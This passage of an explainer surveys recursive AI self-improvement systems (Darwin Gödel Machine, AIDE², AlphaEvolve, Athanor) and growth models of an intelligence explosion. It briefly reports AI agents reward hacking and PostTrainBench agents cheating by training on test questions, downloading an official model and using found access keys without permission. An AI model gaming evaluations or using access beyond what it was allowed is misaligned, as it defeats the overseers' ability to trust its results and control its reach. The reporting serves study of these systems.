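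The search could also take far too long. Schmidhuber's initial proof searcher tries programs that generate proofs, and gives longer programs a smaller share of the time. If the programming language has $K$ instructions, a program of length $l$ gets a share of $K^{-l}$. Suppose there are 50 instructions and the shortest program that finds a useful proof is 20 instructions long. Its share is about 1 in $10^{34}$, so a computer that performs $10^{18}$ steps a second could need around 300 million years to give it a single step. The machine may replace this search with a faster one, but only after it finds a proof that the replacement helps.

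### Replacing proof with testing

The Darwin Gödel Machine drops the proof and tests each change instead. It begins with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and some Python software that lets the model run commands and edit files. One cycle on SWE-bench, a test in which agents fix real problems in Python projects, goes like this:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
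2. A second model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task that the parent failed, including the hidden tests, and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent implements the proposal in its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 tasks. If it can still edit code it attempts 50 more, and the most promising agents go on to another 140.
5. The new agent enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

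The system picks parents at random, with a weight for each agent of

$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}} \times \frac{1}{1+n}$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of tasks the agent solved and $n$ is how many working offspring it already has. An agent that solves half of the tasks and has no offspring gets a weight of 0.5, about ten times as much as an agent that solves a fifth. After four working offspring its weight falls to 0.1, which is only about twice as much. Weaker agents therefore get regular chances to produce something useful. This turned out to matter, because the line that led to the best agent included two steps at which the score fell. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues removed the archive, so that the system always modified its latest working version, the best score was 23%.

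The full system ran for 80 iterations and made one new agent in each. Many agents shared a parent, so there were fewer than 80 successive generations. The best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0% for the first. The best human-designed open-source agent at the time solved 51% of the same tasks. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The score was 38% on the small sample of Polyglot tasks used during the search, but 30.7% is a better estimate because the system selected the winner partly for its score on that sample.

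All of these gains came from changes to the software around the model. The agent became able to view particular lines of a file and replace particular strings, where the original tool could only show or overwrite the whole file. It also began to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best one. The model's weights stayed the same, since retraining a model would have taken far more money and time than the roughly $22,000 and two weeks needed for the SWE-bench run.

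The result is less impressive than it looks. The better agents cost more to run than the first one, so part of the gain came from spending more on each task. Some improvements also depended on the model. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues gave the SWE-bench agent a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it scored 59.5%, against 19.0% for the original software. But the Polyglot agent, developed with o3-mini, scored only about one point higher than its original software when it used either of two Claude models.

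People also fixed much of the process in advance, including the benchmarks, the instructions for o1 and the rule for choosing parents. Other projects fix less in advance. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, in which the system can also edit its procedure for making modifications. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, covered in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), instead chooses parents by estimating how productive their whole line of descendants will be. This suggests that an agent's own score is not a reliable guide to how good its offspring will get.

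### A research agent with a fixed budget

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system from the company Weco AI that improves a research agent, a program that repeatedly edits code to raise a score. Every version gets the same budget, which avoids rising costs. The agent's tasks include training small models and designing algorithms for hard problems like scheduling.

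During each task, the agent uses a public score to guide its attempts. When the money runs out, it submits one solution, which gets a private score on data the agent never saw. The agent's grade is its average private score across tasks. A second agent then reads the earlier versions and their grades and rewrites the code of the best one. The system keeps the new version only if its grade is higher.

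Over eight days, the second agent proposed 99 rewrites and the system accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. In two more runs, the system accepted two and four rewrites. The final agent also matched or beat the engineers' agent on four outside benchmarks, including a weather-forecasting problem unlike any of the original tasks. This is good evidence that the rewrites improved the agent more generally, not just on the tasks used to select them.

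The final agent also did less reward hacking (raising the measured score without doing the intended job). On a separate set of programming tasks, the rate fell from 55% to 32%, compared with 39% for the engineers' agent. Nobody had selected directly for this reduction, although private scoring makes some kinds of cheating useless.

The title slightly overstates what the system did, however. In the eight-day run, the engineers' agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, made the rewrites and stayed the same throughout. The versions it rewrote ran on a cheaper model, Gemini 3 Flash, and never did any rewriting themselves.

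### AlphaEvolve: improving a part of the training process

AlphaEvolve searches for better programs for problems people give it. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that a person has to supply instructions, a starting program and an evaluator that automatically scores new programs. Gemini models then propose changes to the code. The evaluator runs and scores each changed program, and the best correct ones go into a database that supplies examples for later proposals.

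Some of the programs it improved are used to train Gemini. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the system found a better way to divide up large matrix multiplications, which sped up one important piece of code by 23% and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The overall saving was much smaller because that code accounts for only part of the work. If the whole saving came from this change, the code had been taking up about 5% of training time, so no speedup to it could have saved more than that.

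A 1% saving is worth a lot of money on a large training run, but it is small compared with the usual pace of progress. *From AGI to ASI* puts the historical growth in algorithmic efficiency at about threefold a year or more. At that rate, a 1% saving equals about three days of progress. The saving also makes Gemini cheaper to train but no more capable, unless the developers spend it on more training.

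AlphaEvolve also discovered a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources, and it has cut the time needed to optimize low-level code from weeks of expert work to days of automated experiments. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for designing the company's next AI chips. This creates a loop in which Gemini helps to improve the chips and software that will train and run its later versions, but people still choose which parts to work on and write the evaluators.

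### AlphaGo Zero: improving through self-generated data

The second route is to improve the training data without changing the system's design. A clear example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program. It started with the rules of Go and a neural network with random weights, and used no records of human games.

The network looks at a position and produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. Before every move, a search program uses these outputs to explore about 1,600 continuations. The search usually finds better moves than the network would have chosen on its own, so its choices can serve as lessons for the network. The program plays a large number of games against itself this way, and then adjusts the weights to reduce

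$$\ell = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a$$

Here $z$ is the actual result of the game (1 for a win and −1 for a loss), $v$ is the network's prediction of it, $\pi_a$ is the search's probability for move $a$, and $p_a$ is the network's. The full version also has a term that keeps the weights small. The first part trains the network to predict the winner, and the second trains it to choose the moves that the search would choose. A better network makes the search stronger, which produces better training targets for the network.

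Each new AlphaGo Zero network played 400 games against the best one so far, and replaced it in generating training data only if it won more than 55% of them. An equally strong network would pass this test about 2% of the time. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

Developers can do something similar with language models. A model makes many attempts at a mathematical problem, a checker picks out the correct ones, and the developers train the next model on those. *From AGI to ASI* suggests that this method could supply good training data as human-written text runs short, provided that the extra computing spent on each problem makes the answers better than the model's usual ones.

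The filter is essential because models trained repeatedly on unfiltered output from earlier models lose variety and get worse, an effect known as model collapse. In Go, the rules determine who won even if the network misjudges the position, but most text has no such objective check. It is hard to build a good filter for work that people can't evaluate reliably.

### Agents that train another model

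The strongest experiment of 2026 combines better data with better training methods. In *Athanor*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave four Claude Opus 5.5 agents a small language model, Qwen3-4B-Base, which had learned to predict text but not to follow instructions. The agents had to post-train it, which means carrying out the later stages of training that turn such a model into a useful assistant.

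Each agent had eight GPUs (the chips used to train models), some starter code and access to public datasets. The agents chose the data, wrote and changed the training programs, and decided what to try next, with no research advice from people. They could not use a stronger model for help. They could request scores on six kinds of task but could not alter the evaluator. They did not know that a second set of tests existed. Every saved version of the model stayed available, so any agent could build on another's work.

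The campaign took 104 hours and cost about $12,000. The natural comparison is the version of the same model that its developer, Alibaba, had post-trained and released in July 2025:

| Model | Tests the agents could see | Hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 15.9 | 9.2 |
| After the agents' training | 67.3 | 48.2 |
| Alibaba's version | 66.5 | 47.9 |

The agents' version essentially matched Alibaba's, with margins of less than a point. Alibaba's was just ahead under the slightly different settings used during the campaign. The results on the hidden tests matter more than the exact ranking because they show that the agents had not just tuned the model to the tests they could see.

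The agents improved the model by combining known methods. They trained it on worked examples of reasoning, rewarded it for correct answers, averaged the weights of different versions, and trained it on its own better outputs. They also benefited indirectly from stronger models, which had written much of the public data. The agents were good at noticing when data had the wrong format, length or difficulty, but Zhou and colleagues found that the agents rarely checked whether the answers in it were correct.

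Agents had done much worse on a related test earlier in the year. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), published in March, the best agent averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the official versions of the models. By November, *TrainExplorer* (2026) reported 36.5% for an agent using GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the base models, compared with 44.8% for the official version. These results aren't directly comparable with Athanor's. PostTrainBench allows 10 hours on one GPU, while the Athanor team had 32 GPUs for 104 hours, which is more than 300 times as much GPU time. But PostTrainBench lets agents specialize a model for one test at a time, which is easier than making it good at everything.

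Some PostTrainBench agents also cheated by training on the test questions, downloading the official model instead of training their own, or using access keys they had found to generate data without permission. A high score from an agent with fewer restrictions than Athanor's is therefore suspect.

### Division of labor among agents

In the third route, a group of agents with a given amount of computing power changes who does what and how its members share results. If the group gets more done with the same resources, it keeps the new arrangement and reinvests the resources it saved.

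Suppose a group of AI agents uses 100 hours of computing a week, and specialization lets it do the same work in 80. It could use the other 20 hours to develop an agent that specializes in checking data, which might save more time later. The gains can continue if each new specialist saves more computing time than it takes to develop and run. Simply adding agents doesn't count as self-improvement, because the group would need more resources each time.

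There is little evidence that this happens yet. *From AGI to ASI* notes that specialization among current agents is often superficial. Two copies of one model with different instructions still know the same things, unlike a chemist and a lawyer. Groups of agents gain mostly from working in parallel.

The Athanor team fits this description. Its four agents were copies of the same model without assigned roles. They benefited from working together, since ideas and saved models passed between them within hours, and every new best result after hour 21 combined training by several agents. But within the first hour, all four had settled on the same public collection of reasoning examples. They tried few alternatives later and dropped them when the scores were lower. Zhou and colleagues consider this narrow range of ideas the clearest limit on the agents' research. A team of different models might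 have done better.

Earlier versions of Athanor had a central scheduler and required approval for each experiment. Zhou and colleagues found that these controls held the stronger agents back more than they helped them.

### The introspection threshold

Most attempts at self-improvement level off quickly. For example, when a model criticizes and rewrites its own answers, the gains tend to stop after a few rounds, and without outside feedback the model often makes its reasoning worse. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang suggest in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (July 2026) that this is because current models are below an "introspection threshold", above which a system might be able to keep improving itself without outside help.

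The idea comes from the mathematician John von Neumann, who wondered in the late 1940s how a machine could reproduce. Machines usually make things simpler than themselves, whereas living things have offspring at least as complex as they are, and more complex ones evolve over time. He concluded that there must be a critical level of complexity above which a machine can build others at least as complex as itself, and below which each generation is simpler than the last. His self-reproducing machine had two parts, a constructor and a tape with a description of the whole machine. The constructor follows the description to build a new machine and then gives it a copy of the tape. If the description changes, the offspring changes too and passes the change on.

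Zhang, Yuan and Zhang argue that a self-improving AI system must be able to form, access and use a sufficiently complete description of whatever it is improving. The system could then simulate itself, try out a change in the simulation, and adopt the change if it helped. A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that programs can work with their own complete source code, so this process need not be circular.

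Current models have only what the paper calls "quasi-introspection". They can monitor their own work to some extent, but there is no evidence that they have complete access to the weights and processes that produce their answers, or that they can change them. Other possible obstacles are that information flows through the network in one direction for each token, and that the network can do only limited computation in one pass.

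The threshold is a hypothesis, and nobody has a measure of complexity that would show where it lies or how far below it current models are. Crossing it wouldn't guarantee progress either, because Zhang, Yuan and Zhang prove that no general procedure can always decide whether a change is an improvement.

It is also less relevant to systems that build successors. Athanor's agents greatly improved another model without any information about their own weights. A system that modifies itself can run a changed copy on tests, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does, which gives much the same information as simulating the copy internally. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang could fairly reply that such a system depends on tests that people wrote.

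Getting access to a description is also much easier than using it. Today a developer could give an agent a file containing all of its weights, but the agent would have little idea which of the billions of numbers to change. Most of the difficulty is therefore in using the description, and the proposal is least precise about what that means.

### Which systems became better at improving

Nobody has built a Gödel machine that makes useful improvements to a modern AI system, so it has no results to judge. The others all produced something better, but mostly without improving whatever made the changes:

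| System | What got better | What made the changes | Did it get better at making them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Play at Go | A fixed training procedure | No |
| AlphaEvolve | Parts of Google's software and chips | Gemini models in a search program | At most slightly, through cheaper training |
| Athanor | A small language model | Four Claude agents | No |
| AIDE² | A research agent's software | An agent built by engineers | Unclear |
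| Darwin Gödel Machine | A coding agent's software | The coding agent, with proposals from o1 | Probably, at editing its code |

Athanor is the most impressive result in the table, but apart from the notes they kept, the Claude agents were no better at training models afterwards. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) reports that choosing what to try is still a bottleneck for such agents. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) aims to train the skill of improving models into a model's own weights, using records of agents working on many post-training tasks. If this succeeds, the model doing the improving will itself have become better at it.

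Srikanth and colleagues replaced the agent their engineers had built to rewrite other agents with one that AIDE² had discovered. The new agent continued to find improvements, but the results were too noisy, and further runs too expensive, to tell whether it was better at the job. The experiment therefore didn't clearly show that being better at research tasks made the agent better at improving research agents, although the two kinds of work are very similar.

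The best evidence that a system can get better at improving itself comes from the Darwin Gödel Machine. Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran a version in which the original agent made every modification, so new agents could get better at coding but made no modifications themselves. It reached 39% on SWE-bench, compared with 50% for the full system. About 19 of the full system's 30-point gain were therefore possible without improved agents making the modifications, and the other 11 seem to have come from letting them do so. The full system also produced working agents more often, 51% of the time against 33%. On the Polyglot sample, the full system scored 38% and the restricted version 28%, and three runs of the full system varied by only a few points, so the difference is probably not luck.

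But the full SWE-bench run cost about $22,000 and the restricted one about $10,000, so some of the advantage may have come from the extra spending. The comparison also held the number of iterations constant, not the amount of work, so it doesn't show that the system met Sunehag's criterion, which requires each comparable improvement to take less work than the one before. The Darwin Gödel Machine probably became better at carrying out changes to its own code, but it did not get better at deciding which changes to make, because that was done by o1, which stayed the same throughout.

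## When improvement would speed itself up

An AI system that gets better at improving AI doesn't necessarily make progress faster, because the remaining improvements may be harder to find. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that keeping up the same pace in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development has taken far more researchers over time, because the easy discoveries came first. AI research speeds itself up only if the effort going into it grows fast enough to outweigh the added difficulty.

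### The growth equation

The economist Charles Jones devised a model in the 1990s that describes this balance for research in general. Applied to AI, it is

$$g = c\,L^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$$

- $A$ is algorithmic efficiency. It doubles when a given level of performance takes half as much compute.
- $g$ is the growth rate of $A$, or the proportion by which it grows in a month or a year.
- $L$ is research effort, counted in human researchers or their equivalent.
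- $\lambda$ (lambda) is the gain from more effort. If it is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers raises the growth rate by about 52%. A value below 1 means that researchers duplicate some of each other's work.
- $\beta$ (beta) is how fast research gets harder. If it is 0.4, each doubling of $A$ cuts the growth rate that a given number of researchers can achieve by about 24%.
- $c$ is a constant that sets the overall pace.

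If the number of researchers stays the same and $\beta$ is above zero, growth slows down. Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of compute. When efficiency doubles, each AI researcher takes half as much compute to run, so the same chips can run twice as many. $L$ therefore rises in proportion to $A$, and the growth rate varies with

$$A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

Growth accelerates only if $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$, which means that the returns to research, $r = \lambda/\beta$, must exceed 1.

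The size of the AI workforce doesn't affect this condition. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and that a model needs about 500,000 tokens to do a day of a researcher's work. If AI were good enough at research and cost no more to run than it does today, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. Such a workforce could make progress much faster from the day it started, but if $r$ were below 1, progress would then slow down.

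The step from $A$ to $L$ is most secure if $A$ measures the cost of running a model. If it measures the cost of training one, a gain produces a more capable model instead of more copies, and someone has to decide how many ordinary researchers that model is worth. Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that the running-cost version describes a "labour explosion", in which the number of workers grows but their intelligence doesn't. He considers it something of a lower bound, because the workers could also try to make AI smarter.

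### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Consider two cases in which AI does all the research and the first doubling of $A$ takes six months.

In the first case, $\lambda$ is 0.6 and $\beta$ is 0.4, so $r$ is 1.5. Each doubling of $A$ multiplies the growth rate by $2^{0.2}$, or about 1.15, and the next doubling takes only 87% as long. The second takes 5.2 months and the tenth takes 1.7. These times shrink so quickly that even an infinite number of them has a finite sum:

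$$6 + 6(0.87) + 6(0.87)^2 + \dots = \frac{6}{1 - 2^{-0.2}} \approx 46 \text{ months}$$

In the equation, $A$ becomes infinite after about 46 months. This is impossible, so the equation must fail before then. It would probably fail much earlier, because it implies that the 50th doubling takes about five hours, and a large training run now can take three months or more.

In the second case, $\lambda$ is 0.4 and $\beta$ is 0.6, so $r$ is about 0.67. Each doubling takes about 15% longer than the one before, and the tenth takes about 21 months. AI still does all the research, and each improvement still adds to the workforce, but progress keeps slowing.

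If $\lambda$ and $\beta$ are equal, every doubling takes six months. This is exponential growth, in which the growth rate stays the same. The first case is hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises as the quantity grows, and the quantity approaches infinity at a particular date.

| | $r$ | Length of tenth doubling | Gain in $A$ after one year | Gain in $A$ after three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
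| Slowing ($\lambda$ = 0.4, $\beta$ = 0.6) | 0.67 | 21 months | 3.7-fold | 24-fold |
| Exponential ($\lambda$ = $\beta$) | 1 | 6 months | 4-fold | 64-fold |
| Hyperbolic ($\lambda$ = 0.6, $\beta$ = 0.4) | 1.5 | 1.7 months | 4.5-fold | 1,800-fold |

The three cases are hard to tell apart after a year, especially if progress comes in irregular steps. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, treat improvements as separate ideas that arrive at random times, and calculate how many ideas an ideal observer must see to distinguish accelerating from steady growth. If each idea raises $A$ by 10% and the observer accepts a 5% chance of error, their formula gives about 45 ideas for the hyperbolic case above. By then $A$ would have grown about 70-fold, and more than half of the 46 months would have passed. Real observers would need longer, because they don't see every idea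 and don't know the parameters.

### Estimates of the returns to research

Researchers estimate $r$ from the period when people did the research. If $g$ stayed roughly constant while $A$ kept growing, then growth in research effort must have just offset the growing difficulty. In that case

$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} = \frac{g}{g_L}$$

where $g_L$ is the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency tripled every year while effort only doubled, for example, $r$ would be $\ln 3/\ln 2$, or about 1.6.

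Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made this comparison in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), using the number of human researchers in the field as a proxy for effort. They found that AI software was probably improving faster than effort was growing, which implies that $r$ is above 1.

Chan and colleagues, who include Eth and Davidson, use later estimates of $r$ by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for three subfields of AI research. The central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, with 90% intervals of 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of the three intervals include values at which progress would slow down.

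Averaged across the subfields, $\lambda$ is 1.40 and $\beta$ is 1.01, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. Chan and colleagues assume a first doubling of 4.5 months and find that progress becomes ten times faster within about 17 months. Progress that takes a year at today's pace would then take five weeks. Li and colleagues calculate that the equation reaches infinity at 19 months, so the tenfold figure depends on the equation holding close to the point where it must break down.

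These averages give an $r$ of about 1.39, lower than the 1.5 in the first worked case, yet growth accelerates faster. This is because $r$ determines only whether growth accelerates, while how quickly it accelerates depends on the difference between $\lambda$ and $\beta$, which is 0.39 here and was 0.2 in the first case.

The estimate of $\lambda$ is suspiciously high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times faster, although Jones's model assumes that extra researchers get in each other's way. One likely explanation is that the estimate includes gains from compute, which was growing rapidly at the same time. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this would make $r$ too high for a future in which compute stayed fixed.

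The measure of effort is also crude. Ho and Whitfill counted how many different people published papers in each subfield, which leaves out people in neighboring fields whose work contributed. If the number of people left out grew at a different rate from the number counted, the estimate of $r$ could be too high or too low. Other omissions probably make it too low. Most estimates ignore progress after the main stage of training and in the software around the model, and a brilliant researcher may be worth more than any number of mediocre ones.

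Economists have tested such equations on growth of a few percent a year and on workforces that grew slowly, so nobody knows whether they apply to a workforce that expands a hundredfold in a year or two. Some problems also have to be solved in sequence. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* considers how the resulting limits on parallel research could postpone an explosion even if the historical value of $r$ is high enough to produce one.

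### When AI does part of the research

The condition $r > 1$ assumes full automation. While people still do much of the work, a gain in efficiency raises research effort by less. Suppose that a 1% gain in $A$ raises effort by $s$%. The growth rate then varies with $A^{\lambda s-\beta}$, and the condition for acceleration becomes

$$r \times s > 1$$

With full automation on fixed compute, $s$ is 1. With partial automation, $s$ is probably lower, so acceleration is still possible but requires a higher $r$.

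Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, first released in July, estimate where AI research stands on this scale. They ask when AI progress would speed up without more human staff or compute, which they call "self-sustaining acceleration". They break $s$ into two parts: how much a gain in efficiency raises a model's capabilities, and how much a gain in capabilities adds to research effort.

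To measure capabilities, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. The relationship between compute and scores suggests that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. For $r$ they use 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year:

$$r \approx \frac{\ln 3}{\ln 3} = 1$$

The figure for effort is based on annual growth in laboratories' staff (two- to threefold) and in the world's stock of AI chips (about 3.3-fold). When $r$ is 1, research effort has to double each time efficiency doubles. Spread over 4.5 points, that is about 15% more effort per point.

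Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure so far is about 9%, based on the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. They assume that AI added nothing to researchers' productivity at the start of that period and made them four times as productive by the end. The fourfold figure comes from a survey of Anthropic's engineers, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. Taken at face value, it implies a loop strength of roughly 0.6, where 1 is the threshold.

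This gap is weak evidence, because published estimates of growth in algorithmic efficiency range from 1.5-fold a year, for the main stage of training in small models, to tenfold for the whole process. If the tenfold estimate is right and effort still grew threefold, $r$ is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% per point, which the 9% figure would exceed. However, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Total effort may therefore now be growing much faster than threefold, which is a reason to think $r$ is lower than 1. Two of the paper's authors, writing for METR, describe the calibration as "very loose and meant to be a first draft".

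The 9% is also an average over more than a year. A point gained recently was probably worth more than one gained at the start, because early coding assistants could finish a line of code, while later ones can run an experiment. Chan and colleagues conclude that the gains from newer systems are probably approaching the threshold, though nobody has measured them well enough to be sure.

Passing the threshold might produce only a spurt of growth. Suppose training has two stages that each take 50 units of compute, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Making that stage ten times as efficient cuts the total from 100 units to 55. Even making it a million times as efficient can't get the total below 50, so overall efficiency at most doubles. Progress would then slow down unless AI learned to improve the other stage too.

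The acceleration could also be limited to some abilities. AI might become far better at writing efficient training code, where a computer can quickly check the results, without improving much at management or medicine. Self-improvement would still continue, because it depends only on the abilities that AI research uses.

### Loops through chips and money

AI could improve more than algorithms. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy with several research sectors, in which progress in one raises productivity in the others. Better AI software could help engineers design better chips, and better chips could run more AI researchers, who would improve the software further. Higher output also pays for more research, which creates another feedback loop.

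Growth accelerates if these loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, even if none is strong enough alone. In the version of this condition that Cunningham and colleagues use, the strengths of the loops add up, so an algorithmic loop of strength 0.6 and an economic loop of strength 0.5 would together pass the threshold of 1.

In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues fully automate software research and automate just 5% of the work in other sectors. The model reaches infinity within six years. Like the 46 months in the first worked case, this is the time by which the equations must have failed, not a forecast of when anything in particular would happen. They also find that tasks AI can't yet do don't prevent explosive growth if automation of those tasks advances fast enough. This is a big assumption, because there is little evidence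 about which tasks will remain hard to automate.

An earlier article, Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate*, gives rough odds that each of three loops could sustain accelerating progress by itself. The odds are about 50% for the software loop, 65% for a loop in which AI improves chip technology, and 80% for one in which AI increases chip production. Acceleration is more likely still if all three operate together. These odds are judgments supported only by qualitative arguments. The loops considered most likely to sustain acceleration are also the slowest, since building a chip factory takes years while deploying better software can take minutes.

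### Delays and losses between an invention and its use

So far, every improvement has raised research effort at once and in full. In practice, a new training method has to work at large scale, go into a training run and produce a model that passes its evaluations before it can help anyone to find the next method. Many inventions fail somewhere along the way. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* adds these delays and losses to the model. The strength of its feedback loop is

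$$R = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma}$$

Here $a$ is how much a small gain in capability could raise research productivity if nothing were lost, $\chi$ (chi) is the share of that benefit that reaches the next system, and $\sigma$ (sigma) is how much harder the same gain makes further progress. If $R$ is above 1, a small gain leads to larger ones.

Suppose a small gain in capability could make research 3% more productive while making further progress 1% harder. If half of the productivity benefit is realized, $R$ is $0.5 \times 3/1 = 1.5$, and the gains compound. If only a quarter is realized, $R$ is 0.75, and successive gains shrink.

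This is closely related to the earlier condition. With full automation in the growth equation, $a$ corresponds to $\lambda$ and $\sigma$ to $\beta$, so $R$ is $\chi \times r$. An $r$ of 1.5 therefore isn't enough for improvement to speed itself up if more than a third of the benefit is lost. With the average values that Chan and colleagues use, the limit is about 28%.

A laboratory with human staff can still have a high $\chi$. If the staff quickly test the AI's ideas and use the good ones, most of the benefit remains. A fully autonomous laboratory could lose most of that benefit if its ideas kept failing their evaluations.

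Delay doesn't change whether $R$ is above 1, but it limits how fast the gains can compound. A gain grows by a factor of at most $R$ with each pass through the loop. If $R$ is 2 and each pass takes six months, the extra capability can't double more often than every six months, even with unlimited staff and chips. To go faster, the laboratory would have to shorten each pass or raise $R$.

A fixed delay also rules out infinite growth. Ord illustrates this with an example that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Suppose AI researchers take two years to double the speed of the computers they run on. They then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and the total never exceeds four years. Infinitely many doublings fit into those four years only because the time each one takes shrinks toward zero. If designing, building and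 installing new chips always takes at least a month, no more than 48 doublings can fit.

Growth could still be very fast. Li and colleagues show that, with a fixed delay and $r$ above 1, the logarithm of $A$ eventually grows exponentially. With an $r$ of 1.5 and a delay of six months, an $A$ that had doubled 100 times would have reached about 150 doublings six months later. Ord argues that we should expect an explosive process to grow this way by default, faster than exponentially but without ever reaching infinity. So the infinities in the simpler equations are a poor reason to rule out an intelligence explosion, because a more realistic model can remove them and still produce extreme acceleration.

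*Recursive Criticality* also lets research get harder as capability approaches a ceiling, which eventually brings $R$ back below 1. Its simulations place today's AI at 0 and the ceiling at 1, with AGI at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8. Without feedback, AGI arrives in 24 years, a figure chosen to fit surveys of experts. The delay is six months, and only $a$ varies between scenarios:

| $a$ | Highest value of $R$ | Years until AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
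|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no feedback) | 0 | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

The pattern is more informative than the dates, which mean little because nobody has measured $a$, $\chi$ or $\sigma$ and the positions of AGI and superintelligence are arbitrary. Even in the second row, where gains never compound, feedback makes superintelligence arrive about 22 years earlier. Feedback also shortens the second interval proportionally more than the first, so two people could roughly agree on when AGI will arrive but disagree greatly about what happens next.

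The ceiling applies only to one general approach to AI. A new kind of model could raise it and start another period of compounding.

Laboratories also learn from each other, so the loop can run through several of them. Suppose two laboratories each have an $R$ of 0.7 alone, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's improvements. The $R$ of the pair is 1.1, so gains compound across the two even though they would die away in either one alone. An evaluator who measured only the gains inside each laboratory would miss this compounding.

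## What could slow or stop the process

The growth equation treats research effort as a single quantity, so in the equation extra AI researchers always speed up progress. Skeptics doubt this. Some think an acceleration could never last long. Others expect a shortage of chips to limit it, or expect it to take decades to change much outside the AI companies.

### Scarce compute

AI researchers need experiments as well as ideas. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that most compute spending at AI labs goes to experiments, such as testing whether an algorithm still works at larger scale. If a company suddenly had a million AI researchers, they would have to share about as many chips as it had before. More chips take years to arrive. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates about two years for a major upgrade to a chip factory and four to five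 years for Meta's Hyperion data center.

Economists describe this kind of limit with a production function, a formula for the output that a given mix of inputs yields. A common one is

$$F = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\varepsilon-1}{\varepsilon}} + (1-\gamma)L^{\frac{\varepsilon-1}{\varepsilon}}\right)^{\frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon-1}}$$

Here $F$ is effective research effort, $K$ is compute for experiments, $L$ is research labor by people or AI, and $\gamma$ is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, $\varepsilon$ (epsilon), measures how easily one input can replace the other. With equal weights, an elasticity of 0.5 and compute fixed at 1, the formula becomes

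$$F = \frac{1}{0.5/1 + 0.5/L}$$

One unit of labor gives an output of 1, and ten units give 1.82. However large $L$ becomes, output never exceeds 2, because the first term in the denominator stays at 0.5.

There is a ceiling like this whenever the elasticity is below 1, but its height varies enormously:

| Elasticity | Output with 10 times the labor | Output with 1,000 times the labor | Ceiling |
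|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 17 | 512 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | None |

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI's argument that an elasticity of substitution of 0.7, an estimate for labor and capital in US manufacturing, would be low enough to make a software-only intelligence explosion fizzle out. Once research effort reaches its ceiling, progress slows because ideas get harder to find, just as it would with a fixed human staff.

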